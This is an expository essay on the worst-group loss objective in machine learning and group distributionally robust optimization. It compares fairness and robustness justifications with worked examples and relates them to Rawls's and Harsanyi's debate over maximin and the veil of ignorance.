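# Minimizing the worst group's loss: as fairness and as robustness

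## The worst-group objective and the two reasons given for it

The worst-group objective is a rule for choosing among machine-learning models. The designer sorts the cases a model will handle into groups, estimates each candidate model's loss (how badly it does) on each group, and picks the model whose largest group loss is smallest. Computer scientists also call the rule minimax, because it minimizes the maximum loss. Philosophers and economists tend to count benefits instead of losses, so they call it maximin. Researchers have used it to train image classifiers, language models and systems that predict medical outcomes.

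People give two reasons for minimizing the worst group's loss. One is fairness, because the people whom a model serves worst have the strongest complaint against it. The other is robustness, because nobody knows what mix of cases the model will be used on after its release, so it should perform tolerably on every mix. Both reasons lead to the same formula, and many papers give both.

### Loss, risk and the uncertainty set

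A model here is a function that takes an input (a photograph, a medical record) and returns a prediction. A loss function compares the prediction with the correct answer and returns a number that is higher for worse predictions. The simplest loss function returns 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Another common one, cross-entropy, depends on the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model's group risk is its expected loss on cases from a single group.

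Most training uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means minimizing the average loss over the training data, so a group that supplies a tenth of the data gets a tenth of the weight. This is sensible if future cases resemble the training data and it does not matter who bears the errors. Those who minimize the worst group's loss for robustness reject the first condition, and those who do so for fairness reject the second.

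Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its highest expected loss across a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, instead of its expected loss on the training distribution alone. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used a version called group DRO, in which the training data come from known groups and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of those groups. They preferred this to a broader set, such as all distributions within a certain distance of the training data, because a broad set can include implausible distributions and produce pessimistic models. Their method needs a group label for each training example, but the trained model does not use the labels to make predictions.

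### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Group DRO minimizes the worst-case loss over infinitely many mixtures of the groups. This is equivalent to minimizing the largest loss among a small number of individual groups, which is the worst-group objective, and the proof takes a few lines.

Fix a model and write R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ for its risks on the m groups. A mixture is a list of weights q₁, q₂, …, qₘ, none of them negative, which sum to one. To draw a case from the mixture, first pick a group with these probabilities and then pick a case from within that group. The model's expected loss on the mixture is therefore

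q₁R₁ + q₂R₂ + … + qₘRₘ.

Let M be the largest group risk. Replacing every R in the sum with M cannot decrease the sum, and since the weights add up to one, the new sum is M. So no mixture has an expected loss above M. The mixture that puts all its weight on the worst group has an expected loss of exactly M, which makes the largest expected loss over all mixtures equal to the largest group risk. Because this holds for every model, a model that minimizes one quantity also minimizes the other.

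The worst case over all mixtures of groups equals the maximum over single groups for a geometrical reason. The possible mixtures form a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three, and in general a simplex, whose corners are the single groups. The expected loss is a linear function of the mixture weights, and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner. *Change is Hard* (2023), a paper on shifts between subpopulations, states the objective first as the worst case over all unobserved target mixtures, then as the equivalent maximum over groups.

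The derivation assumes that only the shares of the groups can change, while the cases inside each group stay as they were. *ProME* (2026), a paper on group-robust training, calls this subpopulation shift. The derivation also assumes that the set contains every mixture, including those made up of a single group. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) uses the more general fact that adding every blend of the mixtures in a set leaves the worst loss unchanged. But if the designer leaves out some of the single-group mixtures, the worst remaining mixture may not be a single group, and group DRO and the worst-group objective can then choose different models.

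### Three models and two groups

Suppose 90% of the training cases come from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, and a designer has three models to choose from.

| | Majority risk | Minority risk | Average at 90/10 | Largest group risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Model 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

ERM selects Model 1, which has the lowest average risk, 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14. Under the worst-group objective, Model 1 is worse than the other two, which tie because both have a largest group risk of 0.30. The tie is odd, because Model 2 is better than Model 3 for the majority and no worse for the minority. It occurs because the objective depends only on the largest group risk.

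If the minority's share of cases is q, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.40q for Model 1, 0.20 + 0.10q for Model 2, and 0.30 for Model 3 whatever q is. Model 1 has a lower expected loss than Model 2 as long as the minority makes up less than a third of cases. So a designer who chooses Model 2 out of prudence is guarding against a large change in the minority's share, from a tenth to more than a third.

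ERM can neglect the smaller or harder group even when data is plentiful. Mohri and colleagues prove this with a small example in which two groups of equal size share the same input. The correct label is always 1 in the first group, and is 1 half of the time and 0 the other half in the second. A model can only output a single probability for label 1. The average cross-entropy is lowest when that probability is 3/4, which gives the first group a loss of about 0.29 and the second about 0.84. Changing the probability to 1/2 lowers the second group's loss to about 0.69 but raises the first group's to the same value. These losses are computed from the true distributions, so more examples would not change them.

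### The two readings

On the fairness reading, the maximum is taken over groups of people who all have claims on the model, and its purpose is to identify the group that is worst off. The groups exist at the same time, and each bears its own loss. If an operator releases Model 1, members of the majority face a risk of 0.10 while members of the minority face a risk of 0.50, and neither group faces the average risk of 0.14.

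On the robustness reading, the maximum is taken over the mixtures of groups that could occur after release. Only one mixture will occur, and the operator will then face a single expected loss. For Model 1 this loss is 0.10 + 0.40q, where q is the minority share of cases, so it would be 0.50 if only minority cases came in. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, accordingly describe a test on one subgroup as an extreme version of a shift in the mix.

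Mohri and colleagues happen to use different notation for the two reasons. They study federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train one central model without pooling their data. When they discuss deployment, they treat the target as an unknown mixture and take the maximum over a set of mixtures, which can be as large as the full simplex. When they discuss fairness, they shrink the set to the simplex's corners, one for each value of a protected attribute such as gender. This fits the fairness reading well, because a person who belongs to one group experiences the loss on that group, not an average over a mixture. By the argument above, the corners and the full simplex give the same maximum, so a reader can move from one discussion to the other without noticing that the subject has changed.

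### Both reasons in the same papers

The papers that brought the objective into machine learning seldom chose between fairness and robustness as the reason for it. In one sentence of their introduction, Sagawa and colleagues object to models with good average performance because they may violate equity or may rely on spurious correlations, which are cues that work for most training examples and fail elsewhere. One of their test sets consists of bird photographs, and its smallest group is waterbirds in front of land. Only the robustness reason applies to that experiment, because mislabeling a waterbird is not unfair to the bird.

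The year before, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) had made the fairness argument in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their opening example is a speech recognizer that works well overall but badly for speakers with minority accents. They treat accuracy as a resource to allocate and cite the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Their method, however, is distributionally robust optimization.

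Mohri and colleagues give both reasons in one abstract, first a model that suits any mixture of the devices' data and then "a notion of fairness". In their introduction, the main reason is robustness. They imagine a model trained on data from expensive phones, whose users are mostly software engineers or other technical people. It would poorly suit the much wider public with other phones, 95% of whom are not technical people. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, give demographic groups and collections of text as two examples of the same thing, and mention both equitable performance and hedging against unseen shifts. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, start from spurious correlations and then call the worst-group objective the Rawlsian criterion.

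Recent papers still link robustness and fairness. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) lists both among the needs behind its framework. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) places group DRO under Rawlsian fairness, and *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) presents the group DRO problem as a well-studied notion of group fairness. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent statement of both reasons in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, where they group medical patients by the combination of tests they received. They write that how often doctors order each combination may change as clinical practice evolves, and that even if it does not, a low average loss does not mean that the model works for every group. The first point is the robustness reason, and the second is the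 fairness reason, which would still hold if the hospital could predict its future patients perfectly.

A few authors have asked how fairness and robustness relate. Gardner and colleagues call them distinct concepts whose methods share practical goals, including good performance on the worst group. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, says that they "are not the same thing, but they are deeply related", and shows that the worst-group rule can be derived in two separate ways. In one, a player designs a world and an adversary then decides whose place in it the player will take, so the player does best to raise the lowest place. The other has no adversary and starts from axioms about how to rank distributions of welfare. It adds a strong axiom that some shift of welfare from a better-off group to a worse-off group is always an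 improvement, however much of it is lost on the way. In the running example, moving from Model 1 to Model 2 adds 0.09 to the average loss through the majority and removes only 0.02 through the minority. That ratio will not trouble someone who accepts the strong axiom. People who want insurance don't need an opinion on the axiom, but they do need a view about how likely the mix is to change.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, try to merge the two ideas by defining a predictor as fair if its behaviour stays the same when the mix of groups changes. In their example, a classifier gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%, the overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a drop equal to the gap between the groups. This definition measures the gap between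 groups, while the worst-group objective measures how high the worst group's loss is. The same calculation on losses gives Model 1 a spread of 0.40, Model 2 a spread of 0.10 and Model 3 a spread of zero. Model 3 therefore ranks first on stability, even though no group does better under it than under Model 2.

### One formula, different contents

The reason for using the formula matters even if the formula is the same in both cases. Somebody has to choose the groups, the permitted mixtures and the measure of loss, and the two reasons call for different choices.

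If the operator in the running example has good evidence that the minority's share will stay between 5% and 20%, then on the robustness reading the uncertainty set should shrink to the mixtures in that range. The worst case for Model 1 is then 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.18, against 0.22 for Model 2 and 0.30 for Model 3, so the cautious choice is Model 1, which ERM also picked. On the fairness reading the forecast changes nothing, because members of the minority still face a risk of 0.50 under Model 1, whatever their share.

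The two reasons also call for different choices of groups. For insurance, the groups can be defined by any feature whose future mix might shift, including the background of a photograph. For justice, the groups must consist of people with claims, and it matters who shares a group, because a group's risk is an average and can hide a member who does much worse.

The loss is measured against the training data, and Mohri and colleagues concede that their method does nothing about bias in that data. If the recorded salaries of women reflect discrimination, a model can have a low loss on women by predicting those salaries. This is a serious gap in a defence based on justice, but a smaller one for an operator who only wants predictions to match the records under a different mix of groups.

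Konti and colleagues also point out that some patients have had only uninformative tests, so their loss would be high under any model. Training that targets the highest raw loss may therefore focus on groups where little can improve. They instead compare groups by excess loss, the gap between a group's loss and an estimate of the lowest loss achievable for it. Whether this is the right correction depends on the reason for taking the maximum. Someone who defends it as fairness has to say whether a patient has a complaint against a model that does as well for her as any model could. An operator who wants insurance has to say whether it should cover the loss itself or the shortfall from what a better choice of model would have achieved.

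## Maximin as a principle of justice and as a rule for choice under uncertainty

The fairness and robustness arguments for the worst-group objective come from two older bodies of theory that both use the word maximin. In decision theory, maximin is a rule for one person choosing without knowing what will happen. In political philosophy, it is a standard for dividing benefits among many people. The two are easy to confuse because John Rawls discussed both in the same book and connected them with a thought experiment, the veil of ignorance.

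### A rule for one uncertain chooser

The statistician Abraham Wald set out the minimax rule in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). It applies when someone must choose a statistical procedure without knowing which of several distributions the data will come from. The rule is to choose the procedure whose largest expected loss across those distributions is smallest, which doesn't require specifying how probable each distribution is. If there is one distribution for each group, this is the worst-group objective.

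The economist Harsanyi (1975) writes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that maximin and its relatives were the prevailing view of rational choice under uncertainty until the mid-1950s, when theorists noticed what the rules recommended in practice. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that she can take only by flying there. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of the Chicago job is death. Maximin requires her to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she prefers Chicago. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. Harsanyi instead recommends the Bayesian rule of giving every possibility a probability, a subjective one if necessary, and choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

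In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), Rawls agrees that maximin is not a suitable general guide to choice under uncertainty. He thinks it plausible when three conditions hold together: the chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities, she cares very little about gains above the minimum that the rule secures, and the other options have outcomes she could hardly accept. He illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars, shown with the averages added here in the last column.

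| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 |

Maximin selects Decision 3, whose worst result is a gain of $500. But someone who gave the three circumstances equal probabilities would select it too, because it has the highest average. The table fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin leads to reasonable decisions only where it does about as well as maximizing expected utility.

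An operator who releases a classifier will seldom meet all three of Rawls's conditions. She usually has some evidence about who will use it, and accuracy above the guaranteed minimum is usually worth having. The bad outcomes may be intolerable if the classifier reads medical scans, but hardly if it sorts photographs of birds.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a less extreme rule, maxmin expected utility. The chooser holds a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one. She computes an act's expected utility under each distribution in C and ranks acts by the lowest result:

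V(act) = the minimum, over all p in C, of the act's expected utility under p.

If C contains one distribution, this is the Bayesian rule. If C contains every distribution, only the worst possible outcome counts, as in Harsanyi's example of the plane. Group DRO has the same form, with the uncertainty set as C. In the running example of three models, suppose the operator thinks that the minority's share of cases could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The highest expected loss is then 0.30 for Model 1, 0.25 for Model 2 and 0.30 for Model 3, so she chooses Model 2. With the narrower range considered earlier, she would choose Model 1.

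The rule expresses an aversion to ambiguity, or a dislike of betting at unknown odds. Suppose a person thinks that a candidate's chance of winning an election is somewhere between 30% and 70%. A ticket that pays $100 if the candidate wins has an expected value of at least $30, and so does a ticket that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If she ranks bets by their lowest expected value, she will prefer a $100 bet on a fair coin, worth $50, to either ticket. No single probability is consistent with both preferences. If she thought the candidate less than 50% likely to win, she would think a loss more than 50% likely and prefer the second ticket to the coin.

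Harsanyi uses the same two election bets, without the coin, to argue that nobody can avoid subjective probabilities. He says that a person who takes either bet acts as if the result she bet on were at least 50% likely. Once the coin is added, her other choices may not fit that probability. Harsanyi could still call her irrational, because such choices violate independence, one of the technical postulates behind the Bayesian rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler adopt a weaker version of that postulate, so the dispute is about whether a rational person must accept the full version.

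### A principle for dividing benefits

Rawls proposes two principles to govern the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social arrangements. The first, which has priority, gives everybody equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged" and are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The clause about the least advantaged is the difference principle. Rawls measures advantage in primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which people have reason to want whatever their other aims are.

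The principle allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off. In Rawls's example, people born into the entrepreneurial class have better prospects than those born into the class of unskilled workers. The inequality is just if reducing the entrepreneurs' prospects would make the workers even worse off, perhaps because good prospects encourage investment that raises wages. It is unjust if the workers would gain from the reduction. Rawls also mentions leximin, which compares arrangements by how well the second worst-off do when the worst-off do equally well, but he doubts it will be needed in practice.

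Some of his arguments for the principle do not involve risk. He starts from an equal division, since nobody has grounds to expect more than an equal share or reason to accept less. If some inequality would make everyone better off than equality would, people who do not envy one another have no reason to forbid it. But those who gain least can refuse any inequality they find unjustifiable, so the better-off must be able to justify their gains to them.

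Another argument concerns two groups, one more fortunate than the other. Society can maximize the prospects of only one of them, and it clearly should not choose the fortunate group. The alternative to the difference principle is then to maximize a weighted average. Rawls objects that giving any weight to the fortunate group means valuing further gains to people already favoured by nature and circumstance, who had no prior claim to those gains. A utilitarian will reply that a benefit matters whoever receives it. Rawls calls his argument intuitive rather than strict, but neither his objection nor the utilitarian reply depends on a view about gambling.

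Rawls reserves the name "maximin criterion" for the rule for choice under uncertainty. In the revised edition he notes that economists may wish to use it for the difference principle too, but he avoids doing so because he thinks it "undesirable to use the same name for two things that are so distinct". He adds that the name might wrongly suggest that his main argument assumes an extreme aversion to risk.

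By then, economists working on income taxation had taken up the criterion, and Rawls (1974) uses their name for it in the title of *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*. He still insists that the equity criterion and the choice rule are "two very different things", and promises reasons for the criterion that are completely independent of the rule.

### How the veil of ignorance connects them

Rawls's argument from the original position treats the difference principle as something people choose under uncertainty. The original position is an imaginary meeting at which people agree on the principles for their society. They meet behind a veil of ignorance, so nobody knows her class, her talents, her aims in life or her attitude to risk. The veil is meant to prevent bias. Rawls says that a man who knew he was rich might propose a principle that counted taxes for welfare as unjust, and that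 if he knew he was poor he would probably propose the opposite.

The veil turns a conflict between groups into a choice under uncertainty for each person. People who know their group disagree about the three models, since the majority prefers Model 1 and the minority prefers either of the others. Behind the veil, each person must choose a model without knowing which group she belongs to. If she follows maximin, she compares her worst possible outcome under each model and rejects Model 1. A judge who directly compared how the worst-off group fares under each model would use the same numbers and also reject it.

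Rawls describes his two principles as the ones a person would choose for a society in which his enemy was to assign him his place. He adds that the people in the original position do not believe in this enemy and should not reason from false premises. He calls the maximin rule a heuristic device and says that the original position largely meets the three conditions for using it: the veil of ignorance hides all probabilities, his two principles already secure a satisfactory minimum, and other principles might lead to intolerable institutions, such as ones that seriously reduce liberty for greater total benefits.

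This argument is weaker against a mixed scheme that protects basic liberties, provides some form of equal opportunity, guarantees an adequate social minimum and otherwise maximizes utility. Nobody risks an intolerable outcome under such a scheme, so one of the three conditions fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle.

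The counterpart for a model would be to set a ceiling on every group's risk and choose the model with the lowest average risk among those that meet it. A ceiling of 0.35 would exclude Model 1 and favour Model 2 over Model 3. Fear of a disastrous outcome is a reason to set the ceiling, but not to minimize the worst group's loss.

Other philosophers dispute the derivation itself. *The maximin rule argument for Rawls's principles of justice* (1985) holds that even if the parties adopted the maximin rule, it would not favour Rawls's two principles over the alternatives. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson, 2018) also rejects Rawls's conclusion.

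### Harsanyi's equal probabilities

Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls first published on the subject. His chooser assumes that she has the same chance, 1/n, of turning out to be each of the n people in a society. If their utilities are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, her expected utility is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n,

which is the average. A chooser who maximizes expected utility will therefore prefer the society with the highest average, and the veil leads to a form of utilitarianism.

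In the running example, suppose that the training data reflect the population and that loss measures how badly people fare. If the chooser has an equal chance of being each person, she has a 90% chance of being in the majority, so she compares the same averages as ERM and picks Model 1. She would pick Model 2 if she had an equal chance of being in each *group*, but each minority member would then count nine times as much as each majority member.

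Rawls's book discusses the papers from the 1950s, and Harsanyi's 1975 article is partly a reply to it. Rawls accepts that equal probabilities lead to maximizing average utility, but he denies that the parties have any basis for assigning them, since they know nothing about their society that makes one position as likely as another. He also thinks that people choosing for their descendants should want firmer grounds than an assumption of equal probabilities.

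Harsanyi answers that a person who follows maximin also commits herself to probabilities, because she acts as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so, and nothing justifies that. He thinks that all the descendants except the worst-off would have a legitimate complaint against an ancestor who had voted for maximin. His example is a doctor who has a single dose of antibiotic and two patients critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi reads the difference principle as giving the dose to the patient with cancer, because he is less fortunate, but would himself give it to the one who could recover.

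The example is a strong objection to absolute priority for the worst-off. Harsanyi's claim about implicit probabilities is less convincing, at least against the later rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler. The person with the two election tickets values the bet on the candidate as if his chance of winning were 30%, and the bet against him as if it were 70%. She does this because she lacks a single estimate she is willing to rely on, not because she overestimates the chance of either result. Rawls puts his parties in a similar position.

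Rawls also objects to the gamble itself. In an ordinary gamble, one person values all the outcomes by her own aims. Behind Harsanyi's veil, each outcome comes with a different person's aims, so there is no single point of view from which to add them up. Harsanyi replies that the same psychological laws govern everyone. If I had your biology and history, I would have your preferences, so when I compare your situation with mine, I am comparing two situations I could be in. Rawls answers that people have fundamental interests they want to protect, and would not accept just any set of aims as their own.

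In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) defends a position between the two. She keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but denies that a rational person must maximize expected utility. A rational person may be averse to risk and give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Behind the veil, this leads to relative prioritarianism, the view that everyone's interests matter but those of the relatively worse-off matter more. Suppose the chooser in the running example gives the minority's outcome 40% of the weight, although she has only a 10% chance of being in the minority. Model 1 then scores 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.26 and Model 2 scores 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.24, so she picks Model 2, even though she still gives the majority's outcome 60% of the weight.

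Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that when outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's use of the veil recommends some choices that every affected person would rationally oppose and some that are guaranteed to produce a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption of equal chances, at least for Rawls's question. He argues that an agreement on fundamental principles must express moral ideals beyond impartiality, and that these ideals rule out giving the parties the information that equal chances require.

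### Whether the veil makes the two readings one

If the veil argument worked, the fairness reading would be a special case of the robustness reading. The minority could fairly demand of the model whatever a prudent person would insist on if she might turn out to belong to the minority. There are several reasons to doubt that the argument works.

The probabilities behind the veil may express a moral principle rather than uncertainty. Harsanyi says in a footnote that his equal chances can also express the purely moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. Rawls makes nearly the same point as a criticism: appealing to these likelihoods is an indirect way of stipulating the utility principle. On that interpretation, the gamble only restates a moral view that its author already held. An operator's probabilities, by contrast, are forecasts, and they can be wrong, as when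 she expects 10% of her cases to come from the minority and 40% do.

The ignorance also differs in kind. An operator wants to learn the future mix of cases so that she can narrow her uncertainty set. People behind the veil do not know their places because Rawls decided that they should not use that knowledge. A member of the majority who learns which group she belongs to gains no reason to care less about the minority's losses.

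It also matters whether gains and losses fall on the same people over time. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth argued that self-interested people would accept a policy of maximizing total utility because each would probably gain in the long run. Rawls replies that this would be true only if people moved between social positions at random or some mechanism spread the benefits evenly, and that neither happens in society.

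The same test applies to a model. If all users of a speech recognizer met easy and hard recordings in the same proportions, the average error would be the error each user could expect, and a prudent choice for one would be prudent for all. But a speaker with a minority accent has that accent every time she uses the recognizer, so the majority's good results do not make up for her bad ones.

The deepest disagreement is over whether an actual complaint can be answered by appeal to a hypothetical gamble. Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen that standard behind the veil, even at the risk of being a slave. Rawls cannot dismiss what the slaveholder would have chosen as irrelevant, because his own theory relies on an agreement that nobody ever made. He has to show that the parties behind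 the veil would reject the slaveholder's principle.

Critics of the veil argument think a slave can object to the life he is actually living, and that another person's willingness to risk that life does not answer his objection. If they are right, people's claims on one another cannot be derived from what one prudent person would choose, and maximin as a principle of fairness needs its own defence. Rawls's arguments from equality and from undeserved advantages provide such a defence. Someone who accepts the veil can connect the two readings of maximin, but she still has to explain why the chooser should use it, since Harsanyi's chooser, who assumes an equal chance of being anyone, would maximize average utility instead.

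### From primary goods to prediction error

The difference principle is also hard to apply to a model's errors, whatever one thinks of the veil of ignorance. Rawls calls it a very special criterion that applies primarily to the basic structure of society, which he prioritizes because it affects people's lives profoundly and from birth. The least advantaged, for Rawls, are people with poor prospects over a whole life, and as a rough test he suggests counting everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. A model's worst-off group, however, is the one with the highest loss. A speech recognizer might do worst on the accent of a few well-paid foreign executives, whom Rawls's principle would not single out for help.

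Rawls also refuses to apply the principle to every group that loses from a policy. Workers in one industry may suffer from free trade, but the policy is still just if it benefits the least advantaged. If every narrower group could press its claim separately, he says, there would be a chaos of competing claims. Someone who divides a model's users into ever finer groups and calls the result Rawlsian has to explain why the principle applies to those groups but not to the workers in that industry.

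Prediction error is also a poor stand-in for primary goods. People generally want more income and more opportunities, but they do not always benefit from accurate predictions about themselves. If a bank's model becomes better at predicting which members of a group will fail to repay, the group's loss falls, but some of its members may not get loans they would otherwise have received.

An old objection to maximin is that, under the difference principle, whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars can depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. Rawls accepts that this would be extraordinary, but replies that such cases cannot arise in practice, because equal liberty, fair opportunity and an open economy restrict the available choices. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that their method inherits the objections to Rawls, but they cannot use this reply, because nothing similar restricts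 a set of trained models. One model might have risks of 0.10 for the majority and 0.31 for the minority, and another 0.30 for both. The worst-group objective selects the second, which raises the majority's risk by 0.20 to lower the minority's by 0.01.

Finally, Rawls assumes that everyone's physical needs and psychological capacities fall within a normal range, so that questions of health care do not arise. He thought such cases should wait until the theory had dealt with simpler ones. Harsanyi's two patients therefore fall outside the principle's stated scope, as do the patients in many medical datasets on which researchers now train models to minimize the worst group's loss.

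## Which groups and which mixtures the maximum covers

Someone has to list the groups before training starts. For robustness, a good list separates kinds of cases whose proportions might change after release and on which the model's loss might differ. For fairness, it separates people who could have different complaints. One list can sometimes serve both purposes, but researchers built the best-known datasets in this field for robustness.

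### Groups of images and groups of people

Sagawa and colleagues define each group by the correct label and a cue that usually accompanies that label in the training data but doesn't determine it. Two labels and two values of the cue give four groups. A model that relies on the cue will do badly on the groups where the usual pairing doesn't hold.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or a lake behind them and 95% of the landbirds have a forest. This leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on land and half are on water.

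CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the cue is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictory sentences often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so a model can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The three labels, each with and without negation, give six groups. The smallest group is pairs whose second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

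All three datasets suit the robustness reading, because a model that relies on the cue will do worse if the rare combinations become common. They suit the fairness reading less well, because waterbirds and pairs of sentences have no claim to fair treatment. The errors affect the users, and one user will usually bring cases from several groups. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's photographs show waterbirds on land, that group's risk has a weight of one fifth in her expected loss. Since her cases are a mixture of the groups, her expected loss cannot exceed the largest group risk, as long as her photographs within each group resemble those in the dataset. The worst-group objective therefore limits every user's expected loss, but the limit may be far above any user's expected loss. A designer who wanted to be fair to birdwatchers would do better to group the photographs by birdwatcher.

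Blond men are people, so their case is harder. If something important to him depended on the result, a man whom the classifier mislabels could complain that it relied on his gender instead of his hair. But a dark-haired woman labelled blond could make the same complaint, because it is about being judged by a stereotype. Blond men form a group here only because hair colour is the label, and a designer whose task was to detect eyeglasses would need different groups. Still, the division is useful to someone who cares about fairness to men, because most men in CelebA have dark hair and errors on blond men would hardly affect the average for men as a whole.

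A group can have claims without being a demographic group. Konti and colleagues group patients by the tests they received, and they treat the same test done on different equipment as different tests. One of their groups could therefore consist of patients whom a hospital happened to examine with an older scanner. These patients may have nothing else in common, but they seem to have a shared complaint, because they face the same risk of a wrong prediction for a reason that the hospital controls and they do not.

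A demographic label also doesn't guarantee that a group makes sense. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) advise asking who chose and collected the labels, and what assumptions the categories contain. They cite criticism of treating race as an attribute of a person when it is also a matter of institutions and relationships. Their own experiment on US census data combines everyone who is neither white nor black into one group called "other", and the average loss of that group may not describe any community within it.

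If the goal is robustness, a designer can judge a list of groups by its results. Sagawa and colleagues tested a deliberately poor list on CelebA. They replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face as irrelevant attributes. With hair colour, this made 64 groups. The model's accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for training with the correct list and 37.8% for ERM. This result is reassuring for robustness. Someone who defends the objective as fairness has more reason to worry about the substitution, because it groups women without lipstick with most of the men when determining whose loss matters most.

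### How far the mix can move

Group DRO guards against every mixture of the groups, including unlikely ones such as a mixture in which every photograph shows a waterbird on land. A designer who knows something about the groups' likely shares can use a smaller uncertainty set.

In the running example, Model 1 has a lower expected loss than Model 2 when the minority's share of cases, q, is below a third. Both losses rise with q, so the worst case in any range of shares is at the top of the range. If the share cannot exceed 25%, the highest expected loss is 0.200 for Model 1 and 0.225 for Model 2. Model 1 is then the better choice for robustness, although Model 2 is still the better choice for fairness.

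The two readings respond differently to this evidence because q is the probability that the operator's next case comes from the minority. The operator is responsible for all the cases, so she needs q to calculate her expected loss. A member of the minority bears only the losses on her own cases, which come from the minority with probability one. If she learns that her group will make up 8% of users instead of 30%, she still doesn't know any more about how well the model will work for her.

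A group's share does matter to fairness in the limiting case where it is zero, because nobody has a complaint about a model that will never affect anyone in their group. Group size also matters to people who reject absolute priority for the worst-off and want to weigh a large loss to a few people against small losses to many. These people disagree with using the maximum, but they are not predicting which mixture will occur.

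A designer can also limit how far the whole list of weights may move from an estimate, instead of setting a range for each share. *Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* (2023) does this for advice on how to reverse an unfavourable automated decision when the model may later change. The components of its mixture are distributions over the model's possible parameters, not groups of people, but the restriction works in the same way. The set contains every list of weights whose divergence from the estimated weights is at most ε.

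One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p₁, …, pₘ are the new weights and p̂₁, …, p̂ₘ the estimates, it equals

p₁ ln(p₁/p̂₁) + … + pₘ ln(pₘ/p̂ₘ).

If the groups' shares start at 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.09 when the minority's share rises to 25%, 0.20 at a third and 2.30 at 100%. An operator choosing between Models 1 and 2 will therefore choose Model 1 if ε is below 0.20 and Model 2 if it is higher. When ε reaches 2.30, the set includes the mixture made up only of minority cases, and the objective is again the worst-group objective.

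A third approach is to cap the weight on any single group. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) recommends restricting the weights because group DRO can be too pessimistic when a few groups are outliers. If no group can have a weight above 1/k, the worst mixture divides the weight equally among the k groups with the highest losses, so the designer minimizes the average loss of those groups. The paper also proposes ranking the groups by loss and giving each rank a fixed weight, which it describes as a fairness constraint.

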